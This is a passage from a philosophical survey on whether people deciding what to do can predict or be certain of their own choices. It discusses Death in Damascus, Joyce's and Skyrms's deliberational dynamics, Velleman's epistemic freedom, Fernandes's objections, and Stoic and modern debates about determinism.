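If p is 0.8, Death is 74% likely to be in Aleppo, so she has a 74% chance of surviving in Damascus and a 26% chance in Aleppo. The causal rule therefore favours Damascus. But as she leans towards Damascus, p falls and its advantage shrinks. At p = 0.6, her chances are 58% in Damascus and 42% in Aleppo. At p = 0.5, the two cities are equally good. At p = 0.3, Aleppo is better, because Death is only 34% likely to be there.

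Under the causal rule, neither city is *ratifiable*, meaning that neither would still look best once she had settled on it. The evidential rule avoids this problem because it evaluates each city by her chance of surviving given that she goes there. That chance is 10% for both cities, whatever p is.

In Skyrms's model, Tereza starts with some value of p, calculates how good each city looks, and raises her credence in going to the better one. She then recalculates with the new p, and repeats this until nothing changes. She cannot drop the worse option all at once, because it may look better at a later step. *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce 2009) gives an example of a suitable rule. Under this rule, her new credence in each act is her old credence multiplied by the act's expected utility and divided by the average expected utility of all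 the acts, weighted by her old credences.

If surviving is worth 1 and dying is worth 0, the average at p = 0.8 is 0.8 × 0.26 + 0.2 × 0.74 = 0.356. Her new credence in going to Aleppo is therefore 0.8 × 0.26 / 0.356, or about 0.58. The next steps bring her close to an even balance:

| Step | Credence that she will go to Aleppo | Chance of surviving in Aleppo | Chance of surviving in Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|
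| Start | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Under this rule she has to start with some doubt about what she will choose. If p were 1, multiplying and dividing would leave it at 1, even though she would then have a 90% chance of surviving in Damascus. The model therefore suits someone who accepts the weak thesis, that a deliberator is not certain of her choice, but rejects the strong one.

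The balance point moves if one of the options has a drawback. Khan considers a case in which surviving is worth 10 and the journey to Aleppo makes the outcome worse by 1. Staying and fleeing are then equally good when Death is 45% likely to be in Aleppo, which with 90% accuracy means a p of about 0.44. Under the evidential rule, she should stay, because she is equally likely to survive in either city and staying avoids the journey.

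Tereza still has to go somewhere when she reaches the balance. The 2017 blog post *Dicing with death* observes that if deliberation can end in indecision, something else must break the tie. Joyce accepts this, and thinks that she may go to either city and that when she picks one, she does not judge it to be better.

Someone who had no credence about her own choice might reach a similar conclusion, because she would know only that Death is in Aleppo with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and would have no reason to prefer either city. In the three-box problem, however, option-credences rule out one of the boxes. Suppose the agent believes that the predictor is always right, and begins with some credence in taking each box. If she adjusts her credences as Tereza does, she ends up with a credence of two-thirds in taking the red box and one-third in taking the green box. The red box is then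 worth 2/3 × £120 + 1/3 × £90 = £110, and the green box is worth 2/3 × £130 + 1/3 × £70 = £110. The transparent box holds only £100, so she should not take it. Without credences about her choice, she would know only that the red box holds between £90 and £120 and the green box between £70 and £130, and she could not use expected value to exclude the transparent box.

### Joyce on when to act

Joyce uses Skyrms's model to defend causal decision theory against an objection from Andy Egan, who described a case called Murder Lesion in 2007. An assassin is aiming a gun at a king. If she kills him, a golden age will follow, which she values at 10. If she shoots and misses, she will be punished, which she values at −10. Refraining is worth 0. Some people have a brain lesion that makes them more willing to shoot but also makes their hands tremble, so they always miss. Of those with the lesion, 70%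 shoot, compared with 10% of those without it. The assassin knows that 30% of people in her position have the lesion.

At first, shooting has a causal value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4, so it looks better than refraining. But 75% of people who shoot have the lesion, so a decision to shoot would be evidence that she will miss. Egan thought that shooting is the right choice under the causal rule, but that she should clearly refrain.

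Joyce rejects both claims. He thinks causal decision theory tells an agent how to evaluate her options at a given moment, but doesn't tell her to act on that evaluation immediately. She should first consider all her evidence about what her acts would cause, which can include evidence about what she is likely to do. Her evaluation must also be compatible with confidence that she will do whatever is best. The assassin's first calculation fails this test because shooting looks best, but her figures imply that she is only 28% likely to shoot. If she expects to do what looks best, she should become more confident that she will shoot, and so that she has the lesion. She can stop when her credence in having the lesion reaches 0.5, since shooting and refraining are then both worth 0 and she may do either.

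Hájek mentions an argument by Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden that also depends on a person's expectations about her own rationality. They hold that, in certain problems, a person gets the right answer only if she thinks she is unlikely to choose an obviously bad option.

### Whether deliberation produces evidence

Tereza's credence that she would go to Aleppo fell from 0.8 to 0.58 as she worked out which city looked better, although nobody told her anything new. Khan, discussing a later version of Skyrms's model, acknowledges that one could deny that deliberation gives an agent this kind of information, but sets the question aside.

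Joyce thinks an agent can learn about her motives by deliberating. When she finds that an act looks better than her situation as a whole, she becomes more motivated to do it, and people tend to do what they are motivated to do. So when Tereza notices that Damascus looks better, she has a reason to expect she will stay, just as an observer would if he could follow her calculations.

This makes more sense for ordinary people than for ideal reasoners, who would foresee all the steps and learn nothing by taking them. But Joyce does not think his theory depends on the steps. "Talk of deliberation here is a crutch, equilibrium is what matters", he says. He requires that an agent's beliefs about her choice fit with her evaluation of the options, and an ideal reasoner could begin in that state.

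An agent can also treat a change in her credences either as something she has learned about herself, which Joyce calls *free updating*, or as a change she is making, which he calls *constrained updating*. A free updater in Murder Lesion still believes that 75% of people who shoot have the lesion, as do 12.5% of those who refrain, and she ends up with a credence of 0.6 that she will shoot. A constrained updater still believes that 70% of people with the lesion shoot, as do 10% of those without it, and she ends up with a credence of 0.4 that she will shoot. Both have a credence of 0.5 that they have the lesion. Joyce leans towards constrained updating but says he has no principled argument against free updating. The constrained updater does not treat her changing inclination as direct evidence about her brain, but she still needs a credence about whether she will shoot.

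Some of this disagreement may be about how to classify an agent's states of mind. The companion paper by Liu and Price, *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, compares Joyce with the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. Ramsey would have counted as intentions what Joyce counts as beliefs about one's own acts, though both allow that these states come in degrees. But even if p is called the strength of an intention, Tereza still has to combine it with Death's accuracy to estimate where he is, which is how people ordinarily use a credence.

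The same consideration counts against Price's suggestion, in a 2015 talk, that a deliberator has option-credences but they are "muted" and do not guide her decision. Hájek replies that a muted credence is still a credence, so the suggestion is a retreat from the strong thesis. Tereza also cannot apply the causal rule with muted credences, because the rule requires her estimate of where Death is, which depends on p.

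A more serious difficulty is that Skyrms's model assumes Tereza will tend to do what looks best. Suppose she knows that she always runs from danger, whatever she calculates. Then finding that Damascus looks better gives her no reason to lower p from 0.8. Death remains 74% likely to be in Aleppo, and the causal rule still recommends staying, which she probably will not do. Joyce would say that she is not yet in a position to act on her evaluation, because she cannot combine it with confidence in her own rationality. But Hájek replied to Levi that rational people can doubt their own rationality and often should. If he is right, Joyce's condition will sometimes be too demanding, and some people's option-credences will barely change as they deliberate.

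### Certainty without fatalism

Tereza's case is unusual because predicting that she will go to one city gives her a reason to go to the other. Most predictions of one's own acts do not undermine one's reasons in this way. Hieronymi concentrates on "happy cases", in which someone is certain that she will do what she thinks she should do, and at first leaves aside cases in which people expect to decide badly. A woman may be certain that she will marry her partner, and her best friend may be certain of it for the same reasons, since both know what the woman cares about and will find convincing. A person's certainty can even be one of her reasons for acting. For example, someone thinking of becoming a whistle-blower may go ahead partly because she is sure that her resolve will hold.

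Hieronymi therefore goes further than most of Hájek's examples require. Someone could accept that Ruth has a credence of 0.9 that she will take the job and still hold the weak thesis. Hieronymi thinks that Ruth can be certain while she is deciding, and that it would be unreasonable for her not to go on and decide.

This may sound like fatalism, the attitude that one's decisions will make no difference. Hieronymi answers by distinguishing outcomes that are certain from outcomes that are *impervious* to a person's decisions, meaning that nothing she decides will affect them. Everyone dies eventually, so it is better to accept this and plan around it than to deliberate about whether to die someday. But an outcome can be impervious without being certain. Someone might have a genetic condition with a 30% chance of developing into a terminal illness, whatever she does. She does not know whether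 she will become ill, but it would be just as unreasonable for her to try to decide whether she will.

The woman is certain that the marriage will happen because she is certain of what she will decide, and she believes that the marriage depends on that decision. If she concluded that she didn't need to make the decision, she would be mistaken about why the marriage will happen.

The same distinction applies to Vavova's comparison between the woman who may not keep up her marathon training and the athlete who needs to win an entry lottery. Both have a 30% chance of running, but only the woman's chance depends on what she decides. Vavova thinks that someone who views her own conduct only as something to predict becomes alienated from herself and implicitly denies her agency. This is a fair criticism of a runner who treats her training like a lottery, but it does not apply to someone who predicts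 her act by predicting her own decision, because her prediction takes her agency into account.

One might object that a decision requires an open future, because a person cannot seriously ask whether to go for a walk if she is certain of the answer. Hieronymi accepts that the question has two possible answers but denies that a person has to take both seriously. Someone who settles whether twice two is four rules out the answer "no" without imagining that it might be correct, and a parent can decide to reassure a child without imagining a future in which she does not. Hieronymi thinks the future has to be open to a deliberator only in the sense that it depends on her decision.

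The comparison with arithmetic is not exact, since two times two is four whether or not anyone works it out. But this difference supports Hieronymi's view. Checking a sum may be pointless when one already knows the answer, but one still has a reason to decide to marry even if one is certain what one will decide, because the marriage will not happen otherwise.

### Two questions or two standpoints

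Kant tried to reconcile science with human freedom by arguing that science cannot know the activity of the rational will. According to Hieronymi, many later philosophers gave up his metaphysics but kept the idea that a person can look at her future from two separate standpoints, as an agent or as an observer. They have used this idea to argue that a deliberator may or must ignore predictions about herself, and that she cannot, as an agent, regard the act she is deciding on as certain.

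Hieronymi thinks we should drop the metaphor. In her view, the difference between asking "Will I?" and asking "Shall I?" is enough to explain why a prediction is never a decision. But someone answering one question doesn't have to forget the answer to the other. A person choosing a password, for example, should consider whether she is likely to forget it. The volunteer who expects scientists to send her for a walk at lunchtime might decide to go now because she would rather not wait.

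Some of Hájek's acquaintances compare the two standpoints to the drawing that one can see as a duck or as a rabbit but not as both at once. Hájek replies that a person can have a credence without thinking about it. He adds that groups also deliberate and have beliefs, although a group has no experience that could switch between the standpoints. Even if Ruth can attend to only one question at a time, she can think about the salary without losing her opinion about what she will do.

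Hieronymi's two questions resemble a distinction that Liu and Price took from Moran and used to defend the exclusion thesis. They argued that when a guest in a bed and breakfast decides whether to order toast, he thereby settles what he expects to order. This is plausible if he has only the toast to think about. But suppose the owner has watched him for weeks and assures him that he will order it today. If he trusts her, her assurance gives him a reason to expect that he will order toast, but not a reason to order it.

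### Whether such certainty is already a decision

An opponent can reply that the woman who is certain she will marry her partner has already decided to. Her certainty would then be *practical knowledge*, knowledge of one's own actions that comes from deciding on them rather than from evidence. The opponent would also say that the whistle-blower is certain only that her resolve will hold *if* she goes ahead. The exclusion thesis allows such conditional beliefs.

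Hieronymi concedes much of this. The best friend expects the marriage because she knows how the woman will reason from the facts. To make the same prediction on the same grounds, the woman has to consider the facts that will convince her, and she may well decide in doing so. A clearer counterexample would be someone whose certainty does not come from thinking about her own reasons.

Hieronymi describes such a person, a woman who believes her friend's prediction that she will adopt a child but cannot yet see the reasons for adopting that her friend expects her to see. Anscombe's test suggests that she has not decided. If someone asks why she thinks she will adopt, she can say that her friend knows her well, but she cannot yet say what makes adopting worth doing. She may already have made some plans based on the prediction, since people also plan around events they only expect.

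On the opponent's view, the woman must set her confidence aside before she can decide. Hieronymi thinks she should instead become more confident in the prediction as she comes to see the reasons for adopting, because she is finding that her friend was right about her. This seems right, although few people trust a friend so completely that they have no doubt. In a more ordinary case she would be very confident but not certain, which would be a counterexample to the strong thesis but not to the weak one.

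Hieronymi brings back the neuroscientists to provide a case with less room for doubt. A woman who has trouble keeping up her morning walks pays them a small fee to ensure that she will decide to go for a walk at 7:30 every day, and she is confident that they will succeed. The opponent may say that by paying them she has already decided to walk each morning. But one day she wakes to cold, dreary weather and decides to stay on the couch, since she has warm coffee and could walk in the afternoon, when it will be sunny. She still expects the scientists to change her mind, and at 7:30 she thinks, "eh, fine, I'll go for a walk".

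Her decision to hire the scientists cannot be the decision that gets her off the couch, because she has since gone back on it. The opponent might say that she never really decided to stay in and was only resting until 7:30, but she would still have to decide to walk at 7:30, having been certain beforehand that she would. To maintain that people cannot decide to do what they are already certain they will do, the opponent has to say that she loses confidence in the scientists by 7:30, although nothing has happened to make her doubt them.

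The period on the couch is harder to describe, because if she has decided to stay in but is still certain that she will walk, her two views of the morning cannot both be correct. Hieronymi can say that one is an intention and the other a belief, and that they agree again once she decides to walk. A philosopher who thinks an intention is itself a belief about what one will do would have to say that she holds contradictory beliefs until 7:30, or that she never fully intended to stay in.

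## The view that a decision is a belief that makes itself true

Some philosophers hold that an intention is a belief about what one will do. On their view, a woman who decides to go for a walk comes to believe that she will go, and this belief helps cause her to go. They agree with Hájek that a deliberator can have beliefs about the act she is choosing. But Hájek's diner bases his estimate on his tastes and habits, whereas on their view a person who is deciding needs no such evidence, because her belief will help to make itself true.

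### Anscombe on practical knowledge

Anscombe held that people usually know what they are doing without observing themselves, and she called this practical knowledge. A man working a pump can say at once that he is pumping water, whereas a passer-by has to look.

Anscombe explained the difference between an intention and an ordinary belief with two lists. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's list says butter and he comes home with margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping, and it would be silly to correct the list. If the detective has written "butter", the mistake is in the detective's notes. An intention is like the shopping list because the man's acts are supposed to match it, while an ordinary belief is like the detective's notes because it is supposed to match the facts. Philosophers call this a difference in *direction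 of fit*. Anscombe also adopted Thomas Aquinas's description of practical knowledge as "the cause of what it understands".

She did not conclude that an intention is a belief, and her two lists seem to count against that idea. But if the man always buys exactly what is on his list, the list is also an accurate forecast of his shopping. The American philosopher David Velleman thinks a decision works this way. It is a belief, so it ought to match the facts, but it matches them by causing them.

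### Velleman's epistemic freedom

Velleman's *Epistemic freedom* (1989) begins with situations in which a person would be right whichever of several incompatible things she said. One example, adapted from Anscombe, is a doctor who tells a patient, in front of a nurse, that the nurse will take him to the operating theatre. The nurse treats this as an instruction, so it comes true. If the doctor had said "to the ward", that would have come true instead. Even if the doctor has conclusive evidence that the patient will go to the theatre, part of that evidence is that the nurse does as the doctor says, which also shows that he would be right if he said "to the ward". Velleman calls the doctor's position *epistemic freedom*.

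Velleman thinks that a person deciding what to do has the same freedom in what she believes about herself. Alison Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, illustrates his account with Tamsin, who is drawn both to going to bed and to staying up reading. On his account, every agent has a standing desire, perhaps an unconscious one, to know what she is doing as she begins to do it. If Tamsin comes to believe that she will go to bed, she can satisfy this desire by going to bed, and the extra motive may be enough to make her do so. If she comes to believe that she will stay up, the same desire gives her an extra motive to stay up. Either belief would be true if she formed it. For the belief to count as a decision, she must also know that forming it would make it true in this way.

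Tamsin would not be free to believe that she will go to bed if she knew she was glued to her armchair, or if she had almost no wish to go, because the belief would then probably be false. Velleman also accepts that she cannot decide to do something she wants so strongly that she would do it whatever she believed. This implies, strangely, that a starving woman could not decide to eat.

Velleman uses epistemic freedom to explain why people feel free when they deliberate. In his lecture notes *Free Will XV*, Holton quotes Velleman's distinction between a future that the present state of the world does not determine and a future that one could correctly describe in more than one way. Velleman thinks that people are free to describe their future in different ways and mistake this for the freedom to bring about different futures. His explanation is therefore compatible with determinism.

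Holton asks whether one could restate the idea without treating intentions as beliefs. One could say that whichever option Tamsin decides on, she will be right when she announces it. But this only means she usually does what she decides to do, which nobody disputes. Velleman's claim is more interesting because he thinks Tamsin may choose what to believe before anything has settled what she will do.

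### Joyce's version and Ismael's

Joyce took up Velleman's idea in a 2002 reply to Levi. Velleman thinks the belief that constitutes a decision is about an act and causes that act, whereas Joyce thinks it is about the decision, and that having the belief amounts to making the decision.

Write A for Ruth's accepting the job and dA for her deciding to accept it. Ruth thinks the matter is up to her, so she is sure that she will accept if she decides to accept, and that she will decline if she decides to decline. Joyce calls this condition *Efficacy*. If she is certain to decide one way or the other, then

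P(A) = P(dA) × 1 + P(d(not-A)) × 0 = P(dA).

Any evidence about whether Ruth will accept must therefore be evidence about what she will decide. Joyce argues that when a person is deliberating, coming to believe "I decide to accept" (dA) can be the decision to accept. As accepting looks better to Ruth, she becomes more confident of dA, and because this confidence helps to make dA true, it is also evidence for dA. Once she is certain of dA, she has decided. Joyce admits that this would be wishful thinking if her confidence did not help to make dA true.

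Suppose Ruth agrees with her friend on Wednesday that she is 90% likely to accept, then decides on Friday to decline. Her credence in accepting falls from 0.9 to 0, although nobody has told her anything new. Her friend's evidence about her past helped predict her decision, which she now knows.

Joyce developed the point in a 2007 paper arguing against Jeffrey about the Newcomb problem. He argued that an agent's beliefs about what she is about to do are so closely tied to the immediate causes of her act that, by adopting one, she can create evidence that outweighs any earlier correlation. The belief need not cause the act, as long as both come from the same immediate cause. Joyce concluded that a person who regards herself as free does not have to base her beliefs about her act on earlier evidence about what she is likely to do. He restricted this thesis of *evidential autonomy* to acts that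 she is deliberating about now and thinks depend only on her decision.

The philosopher Jenann Ismael compares a decision to a promise. Someone who says "I promise to come" does not check for evidence that she is promising, because saying it is how she promises. Ismael thinks that a person who concludes her deliberation with "I will decline" makes this true in a similar way, and so cannot be wrong about her decision. According to *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Ismael contrasts her view with that of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought that a person's certainty about her own intentions was not knowledge, because it made no sense for her to doubt them. Ismael thinks it is knowledge, though of a degenerate kind because it makes itself true.

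If deciding to decline is believing that one decides to decline, it is not obvious what this belief is about. Fernandes suggests that it gets its content from its tendency to cause the act. Because the belief only tends to cause the act, the comparison with promising can establish less than it might seem to. Someone who says "I promise to come" has certainly promised but may not come, and someone who decides to do something may likewise not do it.

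### A person who keeps three plans in ten

On 20 evenings this winter, Nadia planned to go swimming after work, and she went on only six. Tonight she has planned to swim again, and at six o'clock she decides to go. A colleague who knew only her record would have given her a 30% chance at lunchtime. How confident Nadia may be now depends on how her earlier plans failed. If she never swims without deciding to, then

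P(swims) = P(decides to go) × P(swims | decides to go).

Several different histories could lie behind the same 30%:

| Why she missed 14 swims | Evenings she decided to go | Evenings she swam | Share of decisions she carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| She always decided at six to stay in | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| She stayed in on eight evenings and turned back on six | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| She always set out but turned back | 20 | 6 | 30% |

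If Nadia has never turned back after deciding to go, she can now be confident she will swim. The 14 missed swims gave her colleague good reason to think she would decide to stay in, but she has decided to go. Joyce's thesis fits this case well. While Nadia was still deciding at six o'clock, she did not need to worry that she would probably stay in, because that was up to her.

If Nadia set out on all 20 evenings but turned back on 14 of them, her decision supports the belief that she will swim much less, because she made the same decision every time. Unless something is different tonight, such as a friend waiting for her at the pool, it would be wishful to expect much better than a 30% chance of swimming. Joyce's restriction rules out this case because Nadia has good evidence that her swimming depends on more than her decision.

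Her belief could still help her a little. Suppose she dislikes being wrong about herself, so her chance of swimming is 0.3 + 0.4c, where c is her confidence that she will swim. If she is certain that she will swim, her chance is only 0.7, and if she is certain that she will not, it is still 0.3. Her confidence matches her chance only when c is 0.5. Her belief can therefore influence the outcome, but she lacks epistemic freedom because she could not be certain of either outcome without risking being wrong.

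If Nadia resolved to swim every evening until the spring, her record would matter even if she had never turned back, because keeping the resolution would depend on many decisions she is not making now. Joyce's thesis does not cover those decisions. Marušić, however, thinks a person may sometimes believe that she will keep her own resolution despite such a record. Ramsey thought a person could treat her own future conduct as something to find out, and ask "Shall I be able to keep it up?", only by dissociating herself from her future self.

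### Whether she may form the belief in the first place

If Nadia has never turned back, everyone can agree that her belief is justified *after* she has decided. Fernandes argues that this does not justify Nadia in forming the belief. Following Paul Grice, Rae Langton and Kieran Setiya, Fernandes thinks a person needs adequate grounds before forming a belief. Before six o'clock, Nadia does not have good evidence both that she will swim and that she won't. She knows only that she would have good evidence for whichever she came to believe.

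Fernandes adapts an example from Langton. Carlo always unwraps whatever he expects to get for Christmas, because his mother, Tamsin, finds out what he expects and buys it. He has noticed the pattern. If he comes to believe that he will unwrap a toy bear, or any other reasonable present, he will. Yet he does not seem justified in simply forming the belief that he will unwrap a bear, even once he understands what his mother is doing.

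Joyce could reply that evidential autonomy does not apply to unwrapping a bear, because that does not depend only on Carlo's decision. But then a belief's power to make itself true cannot be what justifies forming it, since Carlo's belief has that power too. Joyce would have to explain why it matters that the belief works through the agent's own decision. The obvious explanation is that agents are entitled to make decisions for practical reasons, but not to form beliefs for such reasons. That makes sense, but it suggests that the permission comes from what is special about decisions rather than from a general rule about beliefs.

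Velleman might find some support in the view that the same evidence can permit more than one attitude. Most philosophers reject this view, but Jackson (2026) argues in *The Case for Epistemic Options* that such cases are fairly common and include predictions about the future. But Velleman needs something stronger, because he thinks a person may believe she will do something even if her total evidence, including complete knowledge of her motives, proves that she will not.

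Fernandes also objects that beliefs based on ordinary evidence can make themselves true. Suppose Tamsin's partner tells her that she will go to bed. She believes him, and her desire to do what she expects to do is decisive, so she goes. She could have had a similar self-fulfilling belief about taking a bath. On Velleman's account, she has epistemic freedom over these beliefs, even though she would only be accepting what someone told her. If these beliefs count as decisions, Velleman has mistaken a prediction for a decision. If they don't, epistemic freedom cannot explain why people feel free about their decisions in particular.

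Joyce and Ismael can say that a belief is a decision only if it comes from deliberating about the options. In her dissertation, *A Deliberative Account of Causation* (2016), Fernandes answers that people also make irrational decisions that do not reflect which option they think is best. She adds that even if Tamsin thinks going to bed and staying up are equally good, Tamsin might still form her belief because of what her partner said. This second reply is less damaging, because someone who has no preference can let a remark settle the matter, as she might by tossing a coin, and it would be natural to say she had decided.

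### Believing at will

Fernandes thinks that these problems have a common source. A belief that would be justified once Tamsin had formed it makes her feel free only if she also seems able to form it. In one of Fernandes's examples, Raamy is so stubborn that if he believed he would swim across a river full of crocodiles, he would do it. But he is so afraid that he cannot imagine himself in the water. He knows the belief would make itself true, yet he does not feel free to swim. Similarly, a student who has never learned what an eigenvalue is cannot form the belief that she will calculate one, although having that belief would require understanding the concept, and she could then do the calculation.

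Velleman therefore has to explain why Tamsin seems able to form either belief. He could say that nothing else she believes rules out either option, but then she would seem free because she does not know what she will do, and he wanted an explanation that did not rely on ignorance. He could say that she forms the belief because she wants to, but then her ability to act on her desires would explain why she feels free, and it would not matter whether her belief was justified. Velleman sometimes calls such beliefs spontaneous or voluntary, but Fernandes objects that people normally find themselves believing things and cannot believe at will. If Tamsin did seem to have a basic power to choose her beliefs, and these beliefs were her decisions, she would already seem to have a basic power to decide. In her dissertation, Fernandes compares this to the German idealist J. G. Fichte's account of freedom,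 which he based on a basic activity of the "I".

This is a strong objection to Velleman's explanation of why people feel free. It is a weaker objection to Joyce, who was mainly concerned with which beliefs and options a rational agent can have. He could accept that people have a basic ability to decide and still hold that once Nadia has decided, she may ignore her record of staying in.

### Fernandes's own model

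Fernandes also explains the feeling of freedom by what a deliberator believes, but she relies on gaps in those beliefs. She takes over Levi's idea of a serious possibility, something that the agent's other beliefs do not rule out. She adds the idea of *practical certainty*, which a person has when she treats a matter as settled for the purposes of her other plans. This does not require a credence of 1. A deliberator regards an option as available only if:

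- it is a serious possibility that she will decide on it;
- she is practically certain that it will come about if she decides on it;
- it is a serious possibility that it will come about;
- it is a serious possibility that it will not come about if she does not decide on it.

She must also have at least two such options and believe they exclude each other. Her beliefs then leave open how she will decide, while her decision settles for her what will happen. Fernandes thinks this combination is why she seems free.

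The requirement of practical certainty explains an example from Peter van Inwagen. A man in a room with two doors knows that one is locked, but not which one. He cannot decide to leave by the left-hand door, because he does not know whether he would succeed, but he can decide to try it. Likewise, a golfer can decide to attempt a difficult putt, but not to make it. If Nadia turned back on 14 of 20 evenings after setting out, Fernandes would say that she can decide to set out for the pool but not to swim. This seems a little stricter than the way people talk, but it identifies what Nadia can safely rely on when she makes plans.

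Fernandes concludes that nobody can deliberate while practically certain of what they will decide. Suppose Matt is practically certain that he will decide to phone his mother on Sunday, and that he will phone if he decides to. He must then be practically certain that he will phone, so not phoning is no longer a serious possibility, and he has only one option left. Fernandes's conclusion is close to what Rabinowicz called the weak thesis. Unlike Levi, she lets deliberators have intermediate credences, because these can help with other decisions, as in the case of Ruth's lease.

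The argument about Matt assumes that an option must be a serious possibility, which Hieronymi would reject. The woman who hires neuroscientists to get her off the couch is certain that she will decide to walk, but she still has to make the decision at 7:30. Fernandes defends her assumption on the grounds that people deliberate to become certain of what they will do, so that they can make further plans, and Matt could already tell his mother to expect his call. Michael Stocker objected in 1968 that a decision may also be needed to fix a person's will, even when she knows what she will do. Fernandes accepts that decisions can do this but thinks her account leaves room for it. The woman on the couch is a difficult case for Fernandes, because the woman can already plan her day around the walk and has only her will left to settle. Fernandes presents her conditions partly as norms that a person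 can sometimes break, so she could treat the woman as an exception, but the woman does not seem to be making a mistake.

### Whether Joyce and Levi disagree

Joyce thought he was refuting Levi's exclusion thesis, which says that deliberation crowds out prediction of one's own acts. He wrote that deliberation "mandates" such prediction. In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price argue that Joyce's notion of evidential autonomy is in effect the exclusion thesis in different words.

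Their argument depends on what counts as a belief. Ramsey distinguished trying to discover whether something is true from having the power to make it true or false, and he thought that a present choice makes something true. On his view, Ruth first forms an intention to decline, which is not a belief, and this gives her evidence that she will decline. Joyce thinks the intention involves a belief, one that supplies its own evidence. One can get from Ramsey's view to Joyce's either by allowing a few special beliefs that need no evidence or by broadening the idea of evidence to include what those beliefs create. Both men think that Ruth does not settle her choice by looking at her record. When Levi denied that she could predict her choice, he meant a prediction based on that kind of evidence, and Joyce does not think she has to make one.

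Liu and Price also point out that a belief can guarantee its own truth without making earlier evidence irrelevant. They imagine a coin whose heads side reads "The result is Heads" and whose tails side reads "The result is Tails". The sentence that lands face up is true because it landed that way, but someone who knew before the toss that the coin was biased should still expect the more likely result. If choosing is different, something about the process of choosing must set the earlier evidence aside. They think this is transparency, meaning that someone who is deciding answers the question of what she will do by considering what to do. They therefore think Joyce's thesis is slightly too weak. He says that a deliberator *need not* follow her evidence about what she will do, whereas they think that by deliberating she has already stopped using it.

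This difference matters if someone reliable tells Tamsin that she will decide to go to bed. On Velleman's and Joyce's accounts, as Fernandes reads them, Tamsin can believe this and still deliberate, because the evidence does not restrict what she may come to believe by deciding. On Levi's account and Fernandes's own, Tamsin cannot deliberate while she is certain that she will decide to go to bed. Price had earlier treated these accounts as different expressions of the same idea. Fernandes objects that even if Tamsin were justified in going against the evidence, this would not weaken the evidence, so it would not give her a reason to stop believing what the evidence supports.

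Liu and Price can answer that when Tamsin starts to deliberate, she only stops using the evidence to answer the question and does not judge it to be weaker. If they are right, Levi and Joyce agree about how she should reach her decision. Levi and Joyce may still disagree about whether she can keep her earlier opinion while she deliberates, and calling the result an intention or a belief does not settle that.

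## The view that a choice can be fixed in advance and still be up to the agent

On Wednesday Ruth has not decided whether to take the job, but her reply may already be fixed. According to *determinism*, the state of the world at any time, together with the laws of nature, allows only one future. If so, events long before Ruth's birth settled which reply she will send on Friday. Levi, Hájek and Joyce disagree about what she may believe about her choice while she is making it, but their disagreement does not depend on whether determinism is true. Some people doubt that she has a choice to make if determinism is true. *Compatibilists* think she would still have one, usually because the earlier causes produce her reply through her own deliberation.

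### The Idle Argument

Cicero's *On Fate*, available in Latin and English at the online Logic Museum, presents an ancient argument that if the future is fixed, there is no point in doing anything about it. A sick man is fated either to recover or not to recover. Whichever is fated will happen whether or not he calls a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. Philosophers named this the Idle Argument because anyone who followed it would never do anything. Cicero adds that the argument works equally well without fate, if one starts from the claim that "you will recover" has been either true or false from all eternity.

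The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who believed that everything happens by fate, objected to the words "whether or not". He allowed that some events, such as Socrates's death on a particular day, are fated whatever anyone does. But if Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, it does not follow that he will have him whether or not he sleeps with a woman. If Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, it does not follow that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent. The patient may likewise be fated both to call a doctor and to recover by doing so. Cicero's translator renders Chrysippus's word for such linked events as "condestinate".

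In Hieronymi's terms, the recovery may be certain, but it is not impervious to what the patient decides. A fatalist could still ask why the patient should bother deciding if he is fated to call the doctor anyway. Chrysippus can again answer that the patient may be fated to call the doctor by deciding to. There is no stage at which the patient could stop and leave the rest to fate. Scholars still disagree about how much this settles. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) defends one version of the Lazy Argument, which the Aristotelian Alexander directed at the Stoics, but concedes that many of his other objections misunderstood them.

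Carneades, a critic of the Stoics, preferred a different argument. If everything has earlier causes, he said, all events belong to one tightly woven web, so everything happens by necessity and nothing is in our power. Since some things are in our power, he concluded, not everything happens by fate. This argument is harder to answer, because a patient's call to the doctor could determine whether he recovers and still not be in his power.

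Chrysippus responded to this kind of argument by distinguishing complete causes from auxiliary ones. The events that prompt a desire are outside a person's power, but they are only auxiliary causes, so the desire may still be within her power. Ruth, for example, did not control whether she received the offer, but the offer alone does not make her accept it. Carneades could reply that her character also helps to explain her answer, and that she did not choose the causes of her character.

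### Whether a deliberator must think her choice is undetermined

In the 1960s, the American philosophers Carl Ginet and Richard Taylor argued that nobody can deliberate about what she already knows she will do. Kapitan (1986), in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, describes their reasoning. Ginet thought that to decide is to pass from uncertainty into a kind of knowledge, so someone who already knows what she will do has no decision left to make. Taylor also argued that a deliberator must believe her choice is undetermined, because she has to regard her act as up to her and could not do so if she thought that conditions beyond her control would produce her choice.

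If Taylor is right, a determinist contradicts herself whenever she deliberates. Peter van Inwagen drew a similar conclusion about anyone who rejects free will. Hector-Neri Castañeda thought our assumption of freedom might be an illusion. If it is, he wrote, the universe is "ugly", because we have to presuppose a falsehood to think about what to do.

Kapitan replies with the example of a hiker who has stopped at a fork in the path. A companion questions him, and he says that he can take either path, depending on which he chooses, and that he cannot yet tell which it will be. Asked whether anything will cause him to choose one of them, he says that as far as he can tell it is entirely up to him. Kapitan thinks we should take the words "as far as I can tell" seriously. On his account, someone regards an act as open to her if she presumes that:

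- she would do it if she chose to, and only if she chose to;
- nothing she believes implies that she will do it, or that she will not.

The second condition, a form of *epistemic openness*, is that nothing the deliberator knows or believes already settles which option she will take. The hiker can meet it even if the state of his brain already settles which path he will take, because he has no beliefs about his brain that reveal which path that is.

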